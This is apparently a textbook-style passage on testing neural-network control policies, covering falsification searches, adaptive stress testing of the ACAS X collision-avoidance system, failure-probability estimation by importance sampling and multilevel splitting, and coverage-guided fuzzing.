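A local search makes a small change to the current disturbance and keeps the change if the score falls. One variant, simulated annealing, sometimes accepts a change that raises the score, which lets it escape a shallow local minimum.

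The cross-entropy method works with a probability distribution over disturbances. It draws a batch of, say, 100, keeps the 10 with the lowest scores, fits a new distribution to those 10 and draws again. The distribution gradually shifts and narrows towards low scores. (The same idea helps with importance sampling, a way of estimating failure probabilities.)

Bayesian optimisation suits slow simulators because it needs fewer simulations, though choosing each one takes more computation. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to all the scores so far. For any untried disturbance $x$, the model gives a predicted score $m(x)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$. A common rule is to simulate next the $x$ with the smallest $m(x) - \kappa\,\sigma(x)$, where a larger $\kappa$ favours disturbances whose predicted scores are more uncertain.

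All of these treat a run's whole sequence of disturbances as a single point. Tree search instead builds the sequence one disturbance at a time. It records which early choices led to good results and returns to them more often, while still trying the others occasionally. Reinforcement learning trains a policy that picks each disturbance based on the current state, so what it learns in one run carries over to similar states in another. The same kind of training produced the Go adversaries, but here the adversary controls the wind or the traffic.

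### When the score points the wrong way

Let the stopping vehicle run for five steps, with the original specification that the gap never falls below zero. From almost every start $x_0$, the gap halves each time, so the smallest gap is the last one:

$$\rho(x_0) = \frac{x_0}{2^5} = \frac{x_0}{32}.$$

A start at 8 metres scores 0.25 and a start at 1 metre scores 0.03. A local search therefore moves towards $x_0 = 0$, where the vehicle stands still at the wall with a robustness value of zero, which isn't a violation. If the search starts below 4 metres, it moves away from the defect, and if it starts above 4 metres, it will probably step over the defect on the way down. A search from 6 metres in 10-centimetre steps tries 4.1, 4.0 and 3.9, and all of them pass. Steps shorter than a centimetre would hit the crash band, but that amounts to trying every start in turn.

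The robustness value correctly measures how close the vehicle comes to the wall, but stopping close to the wall is unrelated to the spike. The harmless rule "advance half the gap" also scores $x_0/32$, and the two policies behave differently only for starts in two narrow bands, 4 to 4.02 metres and 8 to 8.04 metres. In those bands the score drops steeply towards a crash, and a local search can follow that drop. For all other starts the two policies produce identical runs, so no score computed from those runs can reveal the spike.

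The other guided searches have the same difficulty. If the cross-entropy method draws 100 uniform starts and misses both bands, the 10 lowest scores belong to the starts nearest the wall, and the next batch clusters there. Bayesian optimisation fits a model to trials that all lie on a straight line, so the model predicts that the line continues, unless someone has configured it for features 2 centimetres wide.

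The usual remedy is to restart the local search from many random places. This works well when a large area slopes down to the failure, but here the bands cover only 0.6% of starts. With 100 restarts, the chance that at least one begins inside a band is about 45%. Measuring a slope takes at least two runs per restart, so 100 restarts need at least 200 runs, and 200 random starts would also have about a 45% chance of hitting a crash.

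Unlike random sampling, a search that spaces its trials evenly can guarantee finding a crash. If it keeps halving the distance between neighbouring starts, it will find one by its 513th run, when the starts are less than 2 centimetres apart. Random sampling still has a 21% chance of having found none by then. But a tester can't know that 513 runs are enough without knowing the width of the defect, and even spacing quickly becomes impractical as the number of disturbances grows. The simulated humanoid in the next experiment has 47 disturbances, and trying just two values of each would take more than $10^{14}$ runs.

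### Aiming at tasks that look hard

Scores can be just as unhelpful for trained policies. Lin and colleagues mapped the reward across the starting configurations of their four test policies. In Cart Pole, the reward is flat, so it cannot guide a search. In Lunar Lander, where the policy must land a spacecraft on a pad, many safe starts in the middle of the range earn low rewards and draw a reward-guided search away from the failures. In Mountain Car, low rewards surround the failures, so following the reward works well.

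Prior Random Testing spreads tests evenly while favouring the starts that a person thinks are hardest, and it uses no reward. Suppose a quantity ranges from 0 to 1 and earlier tests used 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The midpoint of the widest gap, 0.5, is 0.2 away from the nearest tests, while the endpoint 1 is 0.3 away from 0.7. The next test therefore goes at or near 1, and the one after that near 0.5. With several quantities, the method first sets the one with the largest gap, keeps only the earlier tests that are close on that quantity, and then sets the next.

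This procedure reaches the edges of the range early, which suits tasks where extreme starts are hardest. In Cart Pole, for example, the hardest start should be the one with the most tilt and speed. For Mountain Car, the tester expected trouble in the middle of the range, so a simple formula remaps the range to make the procedure reach the middle early.

All four policies failed from fewer than 0.3% of random starts. The table shows the average number of tests before the first failure, over 20 runs of each search. MDPFuzz is a fuzzer, a tool that mutates earlier tests, and QD is an evolutionary search. Both use the reward.

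| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| QD | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |

On Cart Pole, both reward-guided tools did much worse than random testing. MDPFuzz's count of 96 tests on Mountain Car excludes the 2,000 passing tests it needed for preparation. In the humanoid results, the average advantage over QD was not statistically significant.

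The guesses worked because many failures cluster where the task is hard. Lin and colleagues found these clusters in the expected places whichever algorithm had trained the policy. Their method finds the scattered failures elsewhere only by spreading its tests evenly. The defect in the stopping example is one of these scattered failures, since a person would probably guess, wrongly, that the hardest starts are those closest to the wall.

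### Adaptive stress testing

Finding a failure may not be very informative if the failure is far-fetched. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the test car's lane at the last moment. No policy could avoid the crash, and a search that looks only for crashes will find plenty of these. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failing run instead:

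$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}}\ \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_T \in E.$$

Here $x_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$, $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ is its probability density in state $s_t$, $T$ is the final step and $E$ is the set of failure states.

The method turns this into a Markov decision process in which the tester is the decision-maker. The state is that of the whole simulator, including both the system under test and its environment. The action is the disturbance. The simulator then produces the next state, and the tester receives the reward

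$$R(s,x) = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step.} \end{cases}$$

$R_E$ is a fixed bonus, and $d$ is the miss distance, such as the smallest distance between two aircraft during a run. Like the robustness value, the miss distance guides the search before it finds a failure. After the search finds one, a worse crash doesn't increase the total, and only making the failing run more likely does.

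Using the logarithm works because reinforcement learning adds up rewards, whereas the probabilities of independent disturbances multiply. The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product, so the run with the largest sum is also the most likely one. Suppose a gust follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. A gust of size $x$ then adds $-x^2/2\sigma^2$ to the total, apart from a constant. A single gust of $4\sigma$ lowers the total by 8, while four gusts of $1\sigma$ lower it by 2 altogether. If either would cause a crash, the search favors the four smaller gusts because their total is higher.

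The bonus must be large enough for a failing run to outscore a more likely near miss. If the near miss is 1,000 times as likely, it scores 6.9 more on the logarithmic terms, so $R_E + d$ must exceed 6.9.

Many simulators don't let a tester read their state or set each disturbance directly. Lee and colleagues get round this by choosing random seeds, the numbers that start a random number generator. A given seed always produces the same disturbance, so a list of seeds identifies a point in a run, and the tester can return to that point by replaying the list. At each point, their tree search picks the seed $i$ with the largest value of

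$$r_i + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_i}},$$

where $r_i$ is the average total reward after choosing that seed, $n$ counts visits to the point, and $n_i$ counts how often the search chose that seed there. The second term favours seeds it has rarely tried, and the constant $c$ sets how strongly. Since the number of possible seeds is enormous, the search adds new ones slowly. With the settings used below, it has tried about 25 different seeds at a point after 100 visits. When a run leaves the part of the tree already built, random seeds complete it, which is the same as ordinary simulation. At the end, the search returns the best list of seeds, and anyone with the simulator can replay the failure.

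### Near collisions with ACAS X

Lee and colleagues used adaptive stress testing on prototypes of ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace an older collision-avoidance system called TCAS. ACAS X warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. It chose its advice from tables computed in advance, not with a neural network, although researchers later trained networks to replace the tables of a related version, ACAS Xu. The search would also have worked on a network because it treated the prototype as a black box.

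A failure was a near mid-air collision, which violates the aircraft-separation specification from the first section. Pilots always obeyed the system's advice, after a delay of five seconds for the first instruction and three for later ones. The only random element during a run was how they flew when they weren't following that advice. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) attributes the use of seeds here to the complexity of the simulator, which contains models of sensors, aircraft and pilots. Lee and colleagues drew 100 starting configurations for two aircraft from a model based on US radar data and ran 2,000 simulations of up to 50 steps for each.

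The search found a near collision from 18 of the 100 configurations, while random sampling found none in the same computing time. The search steered pilots toward near collisions from configurations already chosen as risky, so the 18% isn't a collision rate. When other researchers tested a later prototype on nearly 6 million randomly simulated encounters, about 0.017% ended in a near collision.

In several failures, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilots responded. By then, the aircraft told to climb was the lower one, so it climbed towards the other. Other failures needed a pilot to manoeuvre sharply against the advice before obeying it, or to dive suddenly at a passing aircraft. Lee and colleagues judged the sudden dives even rarer than their simulated probabilities implied, because the simulator left out the earlier warnings that real pilots receive.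 The logarithmic term can steer a search towards likely failures only if those probabilities are accurate.

With three aircraft, the search found near collisions from 25 of 100 configurations. In some of these near collisions, all three aircraft received conflicting messages because the system coordinated them only in pairs, so they did not separate vertically. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it, but the search found it without using that knowledge, which is good evidence that the method can uncover real design flaws.

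Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side from 2,700 configurations, rewarding the search when one system failed and the other did not. The search found failures specific to ACAS X from 10 configurations and failures specific to TCAS from 22. The American standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the replacement for TCAS in September 2018. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), researchers have since applied adaptive stress testing to flight management systems, autonomous driving and large language models.

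### Neural controllers in the 2026 competition

The competition reported by Khandait and colleagues is a recent comparison of the searches. Each team runs its tool 10 times on each requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per run, and submits the inputs that caused violations. An organiser then replays these inputs to check them. The teams use their own computers, so simulation counts are easier to compare than running times.

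One benchmark is a neural network that holds a magnet in the air at a requested height. The tester varies the requested height between 1 and 3 over 40 seconds. Whenever the magnet is off by more than $0.005 + 0.03 \times$ the requested height, it must return to within that tolerance within two seconds and stay there for one second. A second version raises the 0.03 to 0.04, which makes violations harder to find. A third has separate requirements for how the magnet moves in the first three seconds. The table covers the format in which the requested height takes a fixed number of constant values. Each cell gives the number of successful runs out of 10 and the average number of simulations in those runs. A dash means no result.

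| Tool | Main search method | Tolerance 0.03 | Tolerance 0.04 | First three seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | random sampling | 10 (277) | – | 8 (457) |
| ARIsTEO | search on a fast approximate model | 10 (129) | 4 (358) | 10 (142) |
| ATheNA | simulated annealing with hand-written scores | 10 (53) | 1 (305) | 10 (228) |
| ForeSee | tree search over parts of the formula | 10 (127) | 5 (809) | 0 |
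| GLLMPro | proposals from a language model | 10 (158) | 10 (170) | – |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | Bayesian optimisation | 10 (76) | 0 | 10 (144) |

The organisers' checking tool did not confirm the ARIsTEO and ATheNA results on this controller, so those two rows are less certain. No tool was best throughout. Bayesian optimisation needed relatively few simulations at the tighter tolerance but found no violations at the looser one. Random sampling was sometimes competitive. When testers could choose the shape of the input signal more freely, random sampling found a violation of the 0.03 requirement in all 10 runs, after 39 simulations on average, compared with 367 for Bayesian optimisation. The averages leave out unsuccessful runs, so ARIsTEO's average of 25 simulations in that freer format covers only the 3 of its 10 runs that succeeded.

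Some of the searches depended on human insight. ATheNA's team studied each model and wrote a score for it by hand. For the 0.03 requirement, this score counted for 80% of the total and ATheNA needed the fewest simulations, but at the looser tolerance ATheNA succeeded only once. A tester could rerun the search with the same score, but would need new insight to write one for another controller.

GLLMPro uses GPT-5, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025, to suggest inputs to try. The prompt contains the requirement, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the scores of earlier trials. GLLMPro was the only tool to succeed in every run at the looser tolerance. On a requirement that a car's speed stay below 120 for 20 seconds, its first trial succeeded in all 10 runs, while random sampling never succeeded. The prompt used the original signal names, "throttle" and "brake", which make full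 throttle an obvious input to try. The benchmark has also been public for about a decade, so it may have been in the model's training data. Either advantage could disappear on an unfamiliar system.

### What a failed search shows

When a search finds no failure, there may be none, or the search may have missed it. Lee and colleagues make this point about the 82 two-aircraft configurations from which they found no near collision. Their tree search approaches the best answer as the number of simulations grows without limit, but that does not show whether it has missed a failure after 2,000 simulations.

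Another benchmark from the competition shows that a failed search can be misleading. A recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs, controls a steam condenser and must hold its pressure between 87 and 87.5 for the last five seconds of a simulation. None of the tools tested on this requirement in 2026 found a violation. But in 2025 a tool called FReaK, which was not entered in 2026, found one in all 10 of its attempts, after 45 simulations on average.

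Part-X, a search method within Ψ-TaLiRo, is meant to be informative even when it finds no violation. It divides the input space into regions and estimates what share of the inputs violate the requirement. For the condenser, Part-X's upper limit on that share was zero, at 95% confidence, although FReaK had found violations in the same input format. The limit was also zero on a gear-changing requirement for which Part-X itself found violations in all 10 runs, after 67 simulations on average, and a limit of zero can't be right if violations are so easy to find. The condenser result may have a different explanation, since the limit covers only the signal shapes Part-X could generate and FReaK's violations may have used others. Khandait and colleagues publish these limits without analysing them in depth.

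Random sampling supports a firmer conclusion. If 1,000 independent random runs all pass, the policy almost certainly fails in fewer than 1% of runs. This doesn't hold for a guided search, because its trials aren't independent draws from normal use. All 1,000 passes may come from a small region that the score led the search to, like the starts near the wall in the stopping example.

A search that finds no failures is more informative if the same search, with the same budget, finds failures in similar policies. That would show that it can find some kinds of failure, though the new policy might fail in other ways. For example, a search that can find the crash from 4.01 metres in the stopping policy might miss a spike half as wide.

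To rule out failures between the trials, the tester needs to know how quickly the score can change. In the stopping example, moving the start by 1 millimetre can change the score by up to 0.4 metres. The run that starts at 4 metres scores 0.125 metres, so it rules out a crash only from starts within about 0.3 millimetres of that point. The tester has to derive the 0.4 figure from the network's weights, because no number of passing runs can establish it.

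## Estimating how often a policy fails

A tester who has found one counterexample still does not know whether the policy fails once in a hundred runs or once in a million. Corso and colleagues point out that this failure probability matters for accepting and certifying a system. The simplest way to estimate it is to run the policy in many randomly chosen situations and count the failures, but this takes very many runs when failures are rare. Importance sampling and multilevel splitting can need far fewer because they test dangerous situations more often than those situations normally occur, then correct the estimate to account for this.

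### Plain sampling and the rule of three

Plain sampling, also called Monte Carlo sampling, estimates the failure rate by drawing $N$ situations independently from the distribution expected in use and dividing the number of failures by $N$. In the stopping example, a tester who tries 100 random starts has a $0.997^{100}$, or 74%, chance of seeing no crashes. With 1,000 starts, the chance is 5%.

A tester who sees no failures can still put an upper limit on the failure probability $P$. All $N$ runs pass with probability $(1-P)^N$. The limit is the value of $P$ at which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

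$$(1-P)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad P = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

If $N$ runs all pass, then the failure probability $P$ is at most about $3/N$, with 95% confidence. This approximation, called the rule of three, works because $\ln(1-P)$ is close to $-P$ when $P$ is small, and $\ln 0.05$ is −2.996. *A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling* (Weng, Capito and colleagues, 2021) uses the exact form, in which a limit of $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\beta$ requires $N \ge \ln\beta / \ln(1-\varepsilon)$ runs without a failure. For a limit of 1% at 95% confidence, that is 299 runs.

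In the stopping example, 100 starts without a failure give an upper limit of 3% on the failure rate, which is ten times the true value. The "95%" describes the procedure, not this particular policy, and means that a tester who follows the rule will set the limit too low at most 5% of the time.

The rule assumes that the runs are independent, that they come from the distribution of situations in which the policy will be used, and that the oracle recognises every failure. The policy also has to stay the same, so if an engineer changes it to fix a crash, the runs from before the fix no longer count. Under this rule, the car company that can tolerate one accident in 100 million miles needs 300 million miles without an accident.

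Estimating a failure probability takes more runs than showing that it is below a given limit. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) show in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* that plain sampling needs about $1/(P\varepsilon^2)$ runs to estimate a failure probability $P$ with a relative error of $\varepsilon$. A relative error of 10% takes about 33,000 runs in the stopping example and 100 million for a policy that fails once in a million runs.

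### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws situations from a different distribution $q$, called the proposal, in which failures are more common. Each failure then counts by its weight, the ratio of how likely the situation is in use to how likely it was in the test:

$$w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}, \qquad \hat{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(x_i)\,\mathbb{1}\{x_i \text{ fails}\}.$$

If the proposal makes a situation 50 times as likely as it is in use, each failure there counts as one fiftieth of a failure. On average the estimate is exactly right, because the $q$ in the weight cancels the $q$ from which the situations were drawn:

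$$\int q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbb{1}\{x \text{ fails}\}\,dx = \int p(x)\,\mathbb{1}\{x \text{ fails}\}\,dx = P_{\text{fail}}.$$

This works only if $q(x)$ is above zero wherever a failure can occur. In the stopping example, a tester who drew starts only from between 4 and 4.1 metres would never see a crash near 8.02 metres, so their estimate would be close to 0.001 however many starts they tried.

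The best possible proposal draws only failures, in proportion to how likely they are in use. Every weight then equals $P_{\text{fail}}$, so a single run gives the exact answer. Building this proposal requires already knowing where all the failures are, so testers approximate it and mix in some ordinary situations in case the approximation is bad. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, draw a share $\alpha$ of situations from a region that looks dangerous and the rest from $p$ itself, so no weight can exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$.

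Dietrich and colleagues use this cap to derive an upper limit on the failure probability, because the usual limit for plain sampling does not apply to weighted results. On a cruise-control task with a failure probability of 0.00845, the gap between their limit and the true value shrank roughly in proportion to $1/N$. With plain sampling it shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so halving the gap took four times as many runs. The advantage was much smaller for a simulated quadrotor, where their learned dangerous region missed some of the failures. After a million runs, their limit was 0.0138 and the plain-sampling limit was 0.0143, while a much larger sample put the true value near 0.0137. Neither controller was a neural network, but the method treats the controller as a black box.

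### Two proposals for the stopping example

Suppose a tester already knows about the crash at 4.01 metres and draws half of the starts uniformly from 0 to 10 metres and the other half uniformly from 4 to 4.1. Between 4 and 4.1 metres, this proposal has a density of $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 10 = 5.05$, so a crash there has a weight of $0.1/5.05$, or about 0.02. Everywhere else the density is 0.05 and the weight is 2.

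The variance of one draw's contribution to the estimate is

$$\int p(x)\,w(x)\,\mathbb{1}\{x \text{ fails}\}\,dx - P_{\text{fail}}^2 .$$

Under uniform starts, the crashes near 4.01 have a probability of 0.001 and those near 8.02 a probability of 0.002. The variance is therefore $0.001 \times 0.02 + 0.002 \times 2 - 0.003^2$, or about 0.0040, which is higher than with plain sampling. If the tester also knows about the second region, they can split the targeted half of the draws between the two regions.

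| Proposal | Weight of a crash near 4.01 | Weight of a crash near 8.02 | Variance per draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from [0, 10] (plain sampling) | 1 | 1 | 0.0030 |
| Half from [0, 10], half from [4, 4.1] | 0.020 | 2 | 0.0040 |
| Half from [0, 10], a quarter each from [4, 4.1] and [8, 8.1] | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.00011 |

The last proposal cuts the variance about 27-fold, so it needs about one twenty-seventh as many runs as plain sampling for the same precision.

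A worse problem with the second proposal than its variance is that the tester probably won't notice anything wrong. In 200 draws, they can expect about ten crashes near 4.01 and have an 82% chance of seeing none near 8.02. If they see none, they will report a failure probability of about 0.0010 with a standard error of about 0.0003, when the true value is 0.0030. The standard error is too small because the tester computes it from the crashes they found, which include none near 8.02. A single crash there would add 0.01 to the estimate and raise it to several times the true value.

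A proposal distribution built around known failures can give an estimate that looks precise but leaves out unknown failures. The cross-entropy method fits its proposal to the failures it has found, and *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) reports that the method's estimates become less stable when the failure region has several parts. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, warns of the same problem.

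Mixing ordinary situations into the proposal limits the error in the estimate if the targeted draws come nowhere near a failure. If all $N$ draws from a half-and-half proposal pass, the failure probability is at most about $6/N$, with 95% confidence, because about half of the draws came from ordinary use.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting approaches failure in stages, each common enough to measure with few runs. It needs a score for each run, such as the robustness value. *Recursive Estimation of a Failure Probability for a Lipschitz Function* (2021) traces the idea to Kahn and Harris.

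1. Draw 1,000 situations from $p$, run the policy in each and score the runs.
2. Keep the 100 situations with the lowest scores. The highest score among them becomes the first threshold, and about 10% of ordinary situations score below it.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 1,000 again, and change each copy slightly at random. Reject any change that takes the score back above the threshold. A further rule for accepting changes keeps the copies distributed as ordinary situations below the threshold would be.
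4. Repeat with lower and lower thresholds until the threshold reaches zero, where failure begins.
5. Multiply the shares from all the stages.

If $F_1, F_2, \dots, F_L$ are the sets of situations below each threshold, and $F_L$ is the set of failures, then

$$P_{\text{fail}} = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1)\cdots P(F_L \mid F_{L-1}).$$

Suppose each of the first five stages keeps 10% of situations, and 30% of situations in the sixth fail. The estimated failure probability $P$ is then $0.1^5 \times 0.3$, or three in a million, from about 6,000 runs. Plain sampling would take about 333,000 runs on average to find one failure. According to *SCARCE* (2026), the number of runs grows with $\log(1/P)$ for this method and with $1/P$ for plain sampling.

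Splitting depends on the score even more than falsification does, because a misleading score gives a false estimate as well as a failed search. In the stopping example, the score can steer splitting towards the wall, as it does the cross-entropy method. If the first batch is 100 uniform starts, there is a 55% chance that none falls in the bands the spike affects. In that case, the first stage keeps the starts within about 1 metre of the wall, the next keeps those within about 10 centimetres, and so on. The threshold never reaches zero, and after six stages the tester would conclude that the failure probability is below one in a million, when it is three in a thousand.

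The formula is still correct. Once the threshold has dropped to the score of a start 10 centimetres from the wall, nearly a quarter of all starts below it are crashes. But the copies move in small steps from survivors near the wall, so they never reach the crashes at 4 and 8 metres. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, describe this kind of trapping when there are several failure regions, and they choose the intermediate stages so that survivors remain in several directions. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines the stages with a mixture of proposals, and reports accurate estimates in numerical examples for probabilities from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-5}$. Neither method would help if the first batch contained no sign of the spike.

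### Learning from weaker versions of a policy

Sometimes the only available result is a pass or a fail, with no useful score. Uesato and colleagues addressed this case in 2018 by learning from policies that fail more often. A policy passes through many weaker versions as it trains, and the failures of those versions are already recorded. Uesato and colleagues trained a second network on these records to predict the probability $f(x)$ that a policy at a given point in training fails from start $x$.

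They then used the predictor $f$ to build a proposal distribution. The program draws an ordinary start $x$ and accepts it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$. If two starts are equally common in use, but one fails a quarter of the time and the other always fails, the program tries the first half as often as the second. If $f$ is accurate, this proposal minimises the variance of the estimate. If $f$ is inaccurate, the estimate may vary widely, but it is still right on average as long as $f$ is never zero where failures occur.

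The tests used a simulated racing car, which fails by hitting a wall, and the standing humanoid. For the humanoid, the predictor-guided search needed a median of 33 episodes to find a first failure, compared with 110,000 for random testing. The expected time fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. For the racing car, the median improvement was 198-fold.

Estimating the failure probability was harder than finding one failure. The table shows how many episodes each method needed for a 95% chance of landing within a factor of three of the true value. Uesato and colleagues had measured that value separately with millions of plain episodes.

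| Task | Plain sampling | With the predictor | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 11,000 | 750 | 14-fold |
| Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34-fold |

The 34-fold improvement on the humanoid is far smaller than the 3,100-fold improvement for finding a first failure.

The method assumes that weaker versions of the policy fail in ways related to the final policy's failures. Suppose an earlier version of the stopping policy had a spike 20 centimetres wide around the same place. It would crash far more often, and the predictor would learn to predict failures near 4 and 8 metres. If the spike appeared only at the end of training, data from the earlier versions would not help the predictor find it. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running plain sampling and using its estimate if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the computation, but it doesn't help with failures too rare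 for plain sampling to find.

### Driving in simulated traffic

O'Kelly and colleagues, also in 2018, applied importance sampling to complete driving policies on a simulated 2-kilometre stretch of a California highway. Five other vehicles drove according to networks trained to imitate recorded human drivers. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold. The cross-entropy method learned a proposal distribution in which the other vehicles boxed in the test car and those behind it drove faster. Sampling from this distribution produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling.

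The table gives some of their estimates, in dangerous runs per million, with standard errors.

| Policy and threshold | Plain sampling | Cross-entropy proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Laser-ranging policy, 0.14 s | 12 ± 3 (1.3 million runs) | 20 ± 9 (100,000 runs) |
| Laser-ranging policy, 0.19 s | 1,330 ± 32 (1.3 million runs) | 1,080 ± 95 (100,000 runs) |
| Camera-based policy, 0.22 s | 113 ± 46 (50,000 runs) | 59 ± 18 (50,000 runs) |
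| Camera-based policy, 0.24 s | 432 ± 90 (50,000 runs) | 190 ± 31 (50,000 runs) |

These run counts exclude the runs used to learn the proposal. For the laser-ranging policy, learning took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs, which brings the total to 600,000. Plain sampling with that many runs would have had a standard error of about 5 per million at the 0.14-second threshold, lower than the proposal's 9. Learning took far fewer runs for the camera-based policy, at 20 rounds of 1,000.

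The proposal's estimate is also lower than the plain estimate in seven of the eight reported comparisons, and in two of them the difference is about 2.5 standard errors. One would expect this if the proposal seldom sampled some of the dangerous situations. The evidence is weak, though, because the comparisons at different thresholds reuse the same runs.

A much newer study estimates a crash rate for a whole driving system in city traffic. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) set out their method in Part I of *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* and apply it in Part II to Autoware.Universe, an open-source system that combines neural networks with hand-written code. At each moment, the simulator looks for the nearby vehicle most likely to cause a crash and makes its dangerous manoeuvres more frequent, while all the others drive normally. The weight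 of a run is a product over its time steps:

$$w = \prod_{k} \frac{p(u_k \mid s_k)}{q(u_k \mid s_k)},$$

where $u_k$ is what the surrounding vehicles do at step $k$ and $s_k$ is the state of the traffic. Suppose a human driver would cut in 1 time in 1,000 and the simulator raises this to 1 in 10. A cut-in then multiplies the weight by 0.01, and no cut-in multiplies it by $0.999/0.9$, or 1.11. After 50 such moments without a cut-in, the weight would be about 185, and one crash of some other kind would dominate the estimate. Changing only one vehicle, and only at critical moments, helps to keep the weights under control.

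Liu and colleagues estimate that Autoware.Universe crashes once every 332 miles, about 1,000 times the rate of human drivers. They also found that it stopped unexpectedly in some roundabouts, a fault its developers then fixed. Importance sampling is hardly necessary for a crash rate this high, since plain simulation would measure it to within 10% in about 33,000 miles. For a system as safe as a human driver, the same precision would take about 33 million miles.

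### What the estimate depends on

A policy's failure probability depends on the distribution of situations it faces. The stopping policy has a 0.3% chance of failing when starts are drawn uniformly from 0 to 10 metres, but a 10% chance for starts between 4 and 4.1 metres. Autoware.Universe hit a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk in 79% of Liu and colleagues' test cases, but they had deliberately included many difficult ones, so this is not how often the software would hit pedestrians in traffic.

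Driving studies have to learn their distribution from recorded traffic, which contains few crashes. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) argues that rare-event simulation often relies on simplified random models, which can make the traffic unrealistic. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) adds that real crashes usually develop over time, so a simulator must also accurately reproduce the events leading up to them.

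Liu and colleagues checked their simulator by running it with only simulated human drivers. The simulator produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in police-area statistics for Michigan. But they had adjusted how often the simulated drivers make mistakes until the mix of crashes matched real data, so the close agreement is partly by design. The agreement also doesn't show that people would drive the same way around an automated car.

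The simulator can also hide a failure completely. If a simulated sensor rounded distances to the nearest 10 centimetres, the stopping policy would receive 4.0 or 4.1 metres but never 4.01, so it would never crash. The tester could run it a billion times and report a failure probability below three in a billion, even if a vehicle with a more precise sensor crashed from three starts in a thousand. The margin of error accounts only for chance in sampling the starts, not for errors in the simulator.

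If only the distribution changes, and the new one is never more than $c$ times as dense as the old one, the failure probability increases by at most a factor of $c$. Moving the stopping vehicle's starts from [0, 10] to [3, 5] makes each remaining start five times as likely, so the failure probability can be at most 1.5%, and it is in fact 0.5%. Testers can also reuse old runs by recomputing their weights for the new distribution, provided the runs covered the situations that have become more common.

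No such limit applies when an adversary chooses the situation. Although Liu and colleagues simulate adversarial traffic, the weights remove its effect, so their crash rate describes ordinary traffic rather than traffic in which someone is trying to cause a crash. KataGo's ordinary games against human players would not have shown how often it loses to the cyclic adversary. An attacker who places the stopping vehicle at 4.01 metres raises the failure probability from 0.003 to 1.

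## Coverage-guided testing: rewarding tests for reaching something new

Falsification and multilevel splitting follow a score, which in the stopping example leads them to the wall and away from the spike. Coverage-guided testing also builds on a test if it made the policy do something that no earlier test had. The idea comes from fuzzing, which tests ordinary software by running it on huge numbers of randomly altered inputs. Many fuzzers record which parts of the program each input runs, and keep an input to alter further if it reached a new part. In a neural network, nearly every input runs the same code, so people who test policies have to define coverage another way.

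### The fuzzing loop

A fuzzer for policies keeps a pool of tests, called seeds. A seed is usually a starting state, such as the positions of all the cars at the beginning of a drive. The fuzzer fills the pool with random starting states and then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a seed, favouring those that look promising.
2. Mutate it, which means changing it slightly at random.
3. Run the policy from the mutated start.
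4. Apply the oracle, and record the start if the run failed.
5. If the run passed, decide whether to add the mutated start to the pool.

Fuzzers differ mainly in how they pick seeds and which passing tests they keep. A fuzzer that kept only tests with a lower score would be a local search from many starting points. A coverage-guided fuzzer also keeps tests that scored no better but reached something new.

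In the stopping example, a vehicle that starts at 4.003 metres advances 3.20 metres and stops safely 0.80 metres from the wall. If the fuzzer keeps this start and changes it by up to a centimetre either way, each new test has a 40% chance of crashing, compared with 0.3% for a random start. But the fuzzer first needs about 167 random tests on average to find a start in one of the two narrow bands that the spike affects, while random testing finds a crash after about 333. Even a perfect rule for choosing which tests to keep would therefore only roughly halve the number of tests needed.

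### Neurons, states, sequences and behaviours

DeepXplore, a 2017 tool for testing image networks, introduced neuron coverage, which is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test has activated. Several later tools refined this measure, according to *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024).

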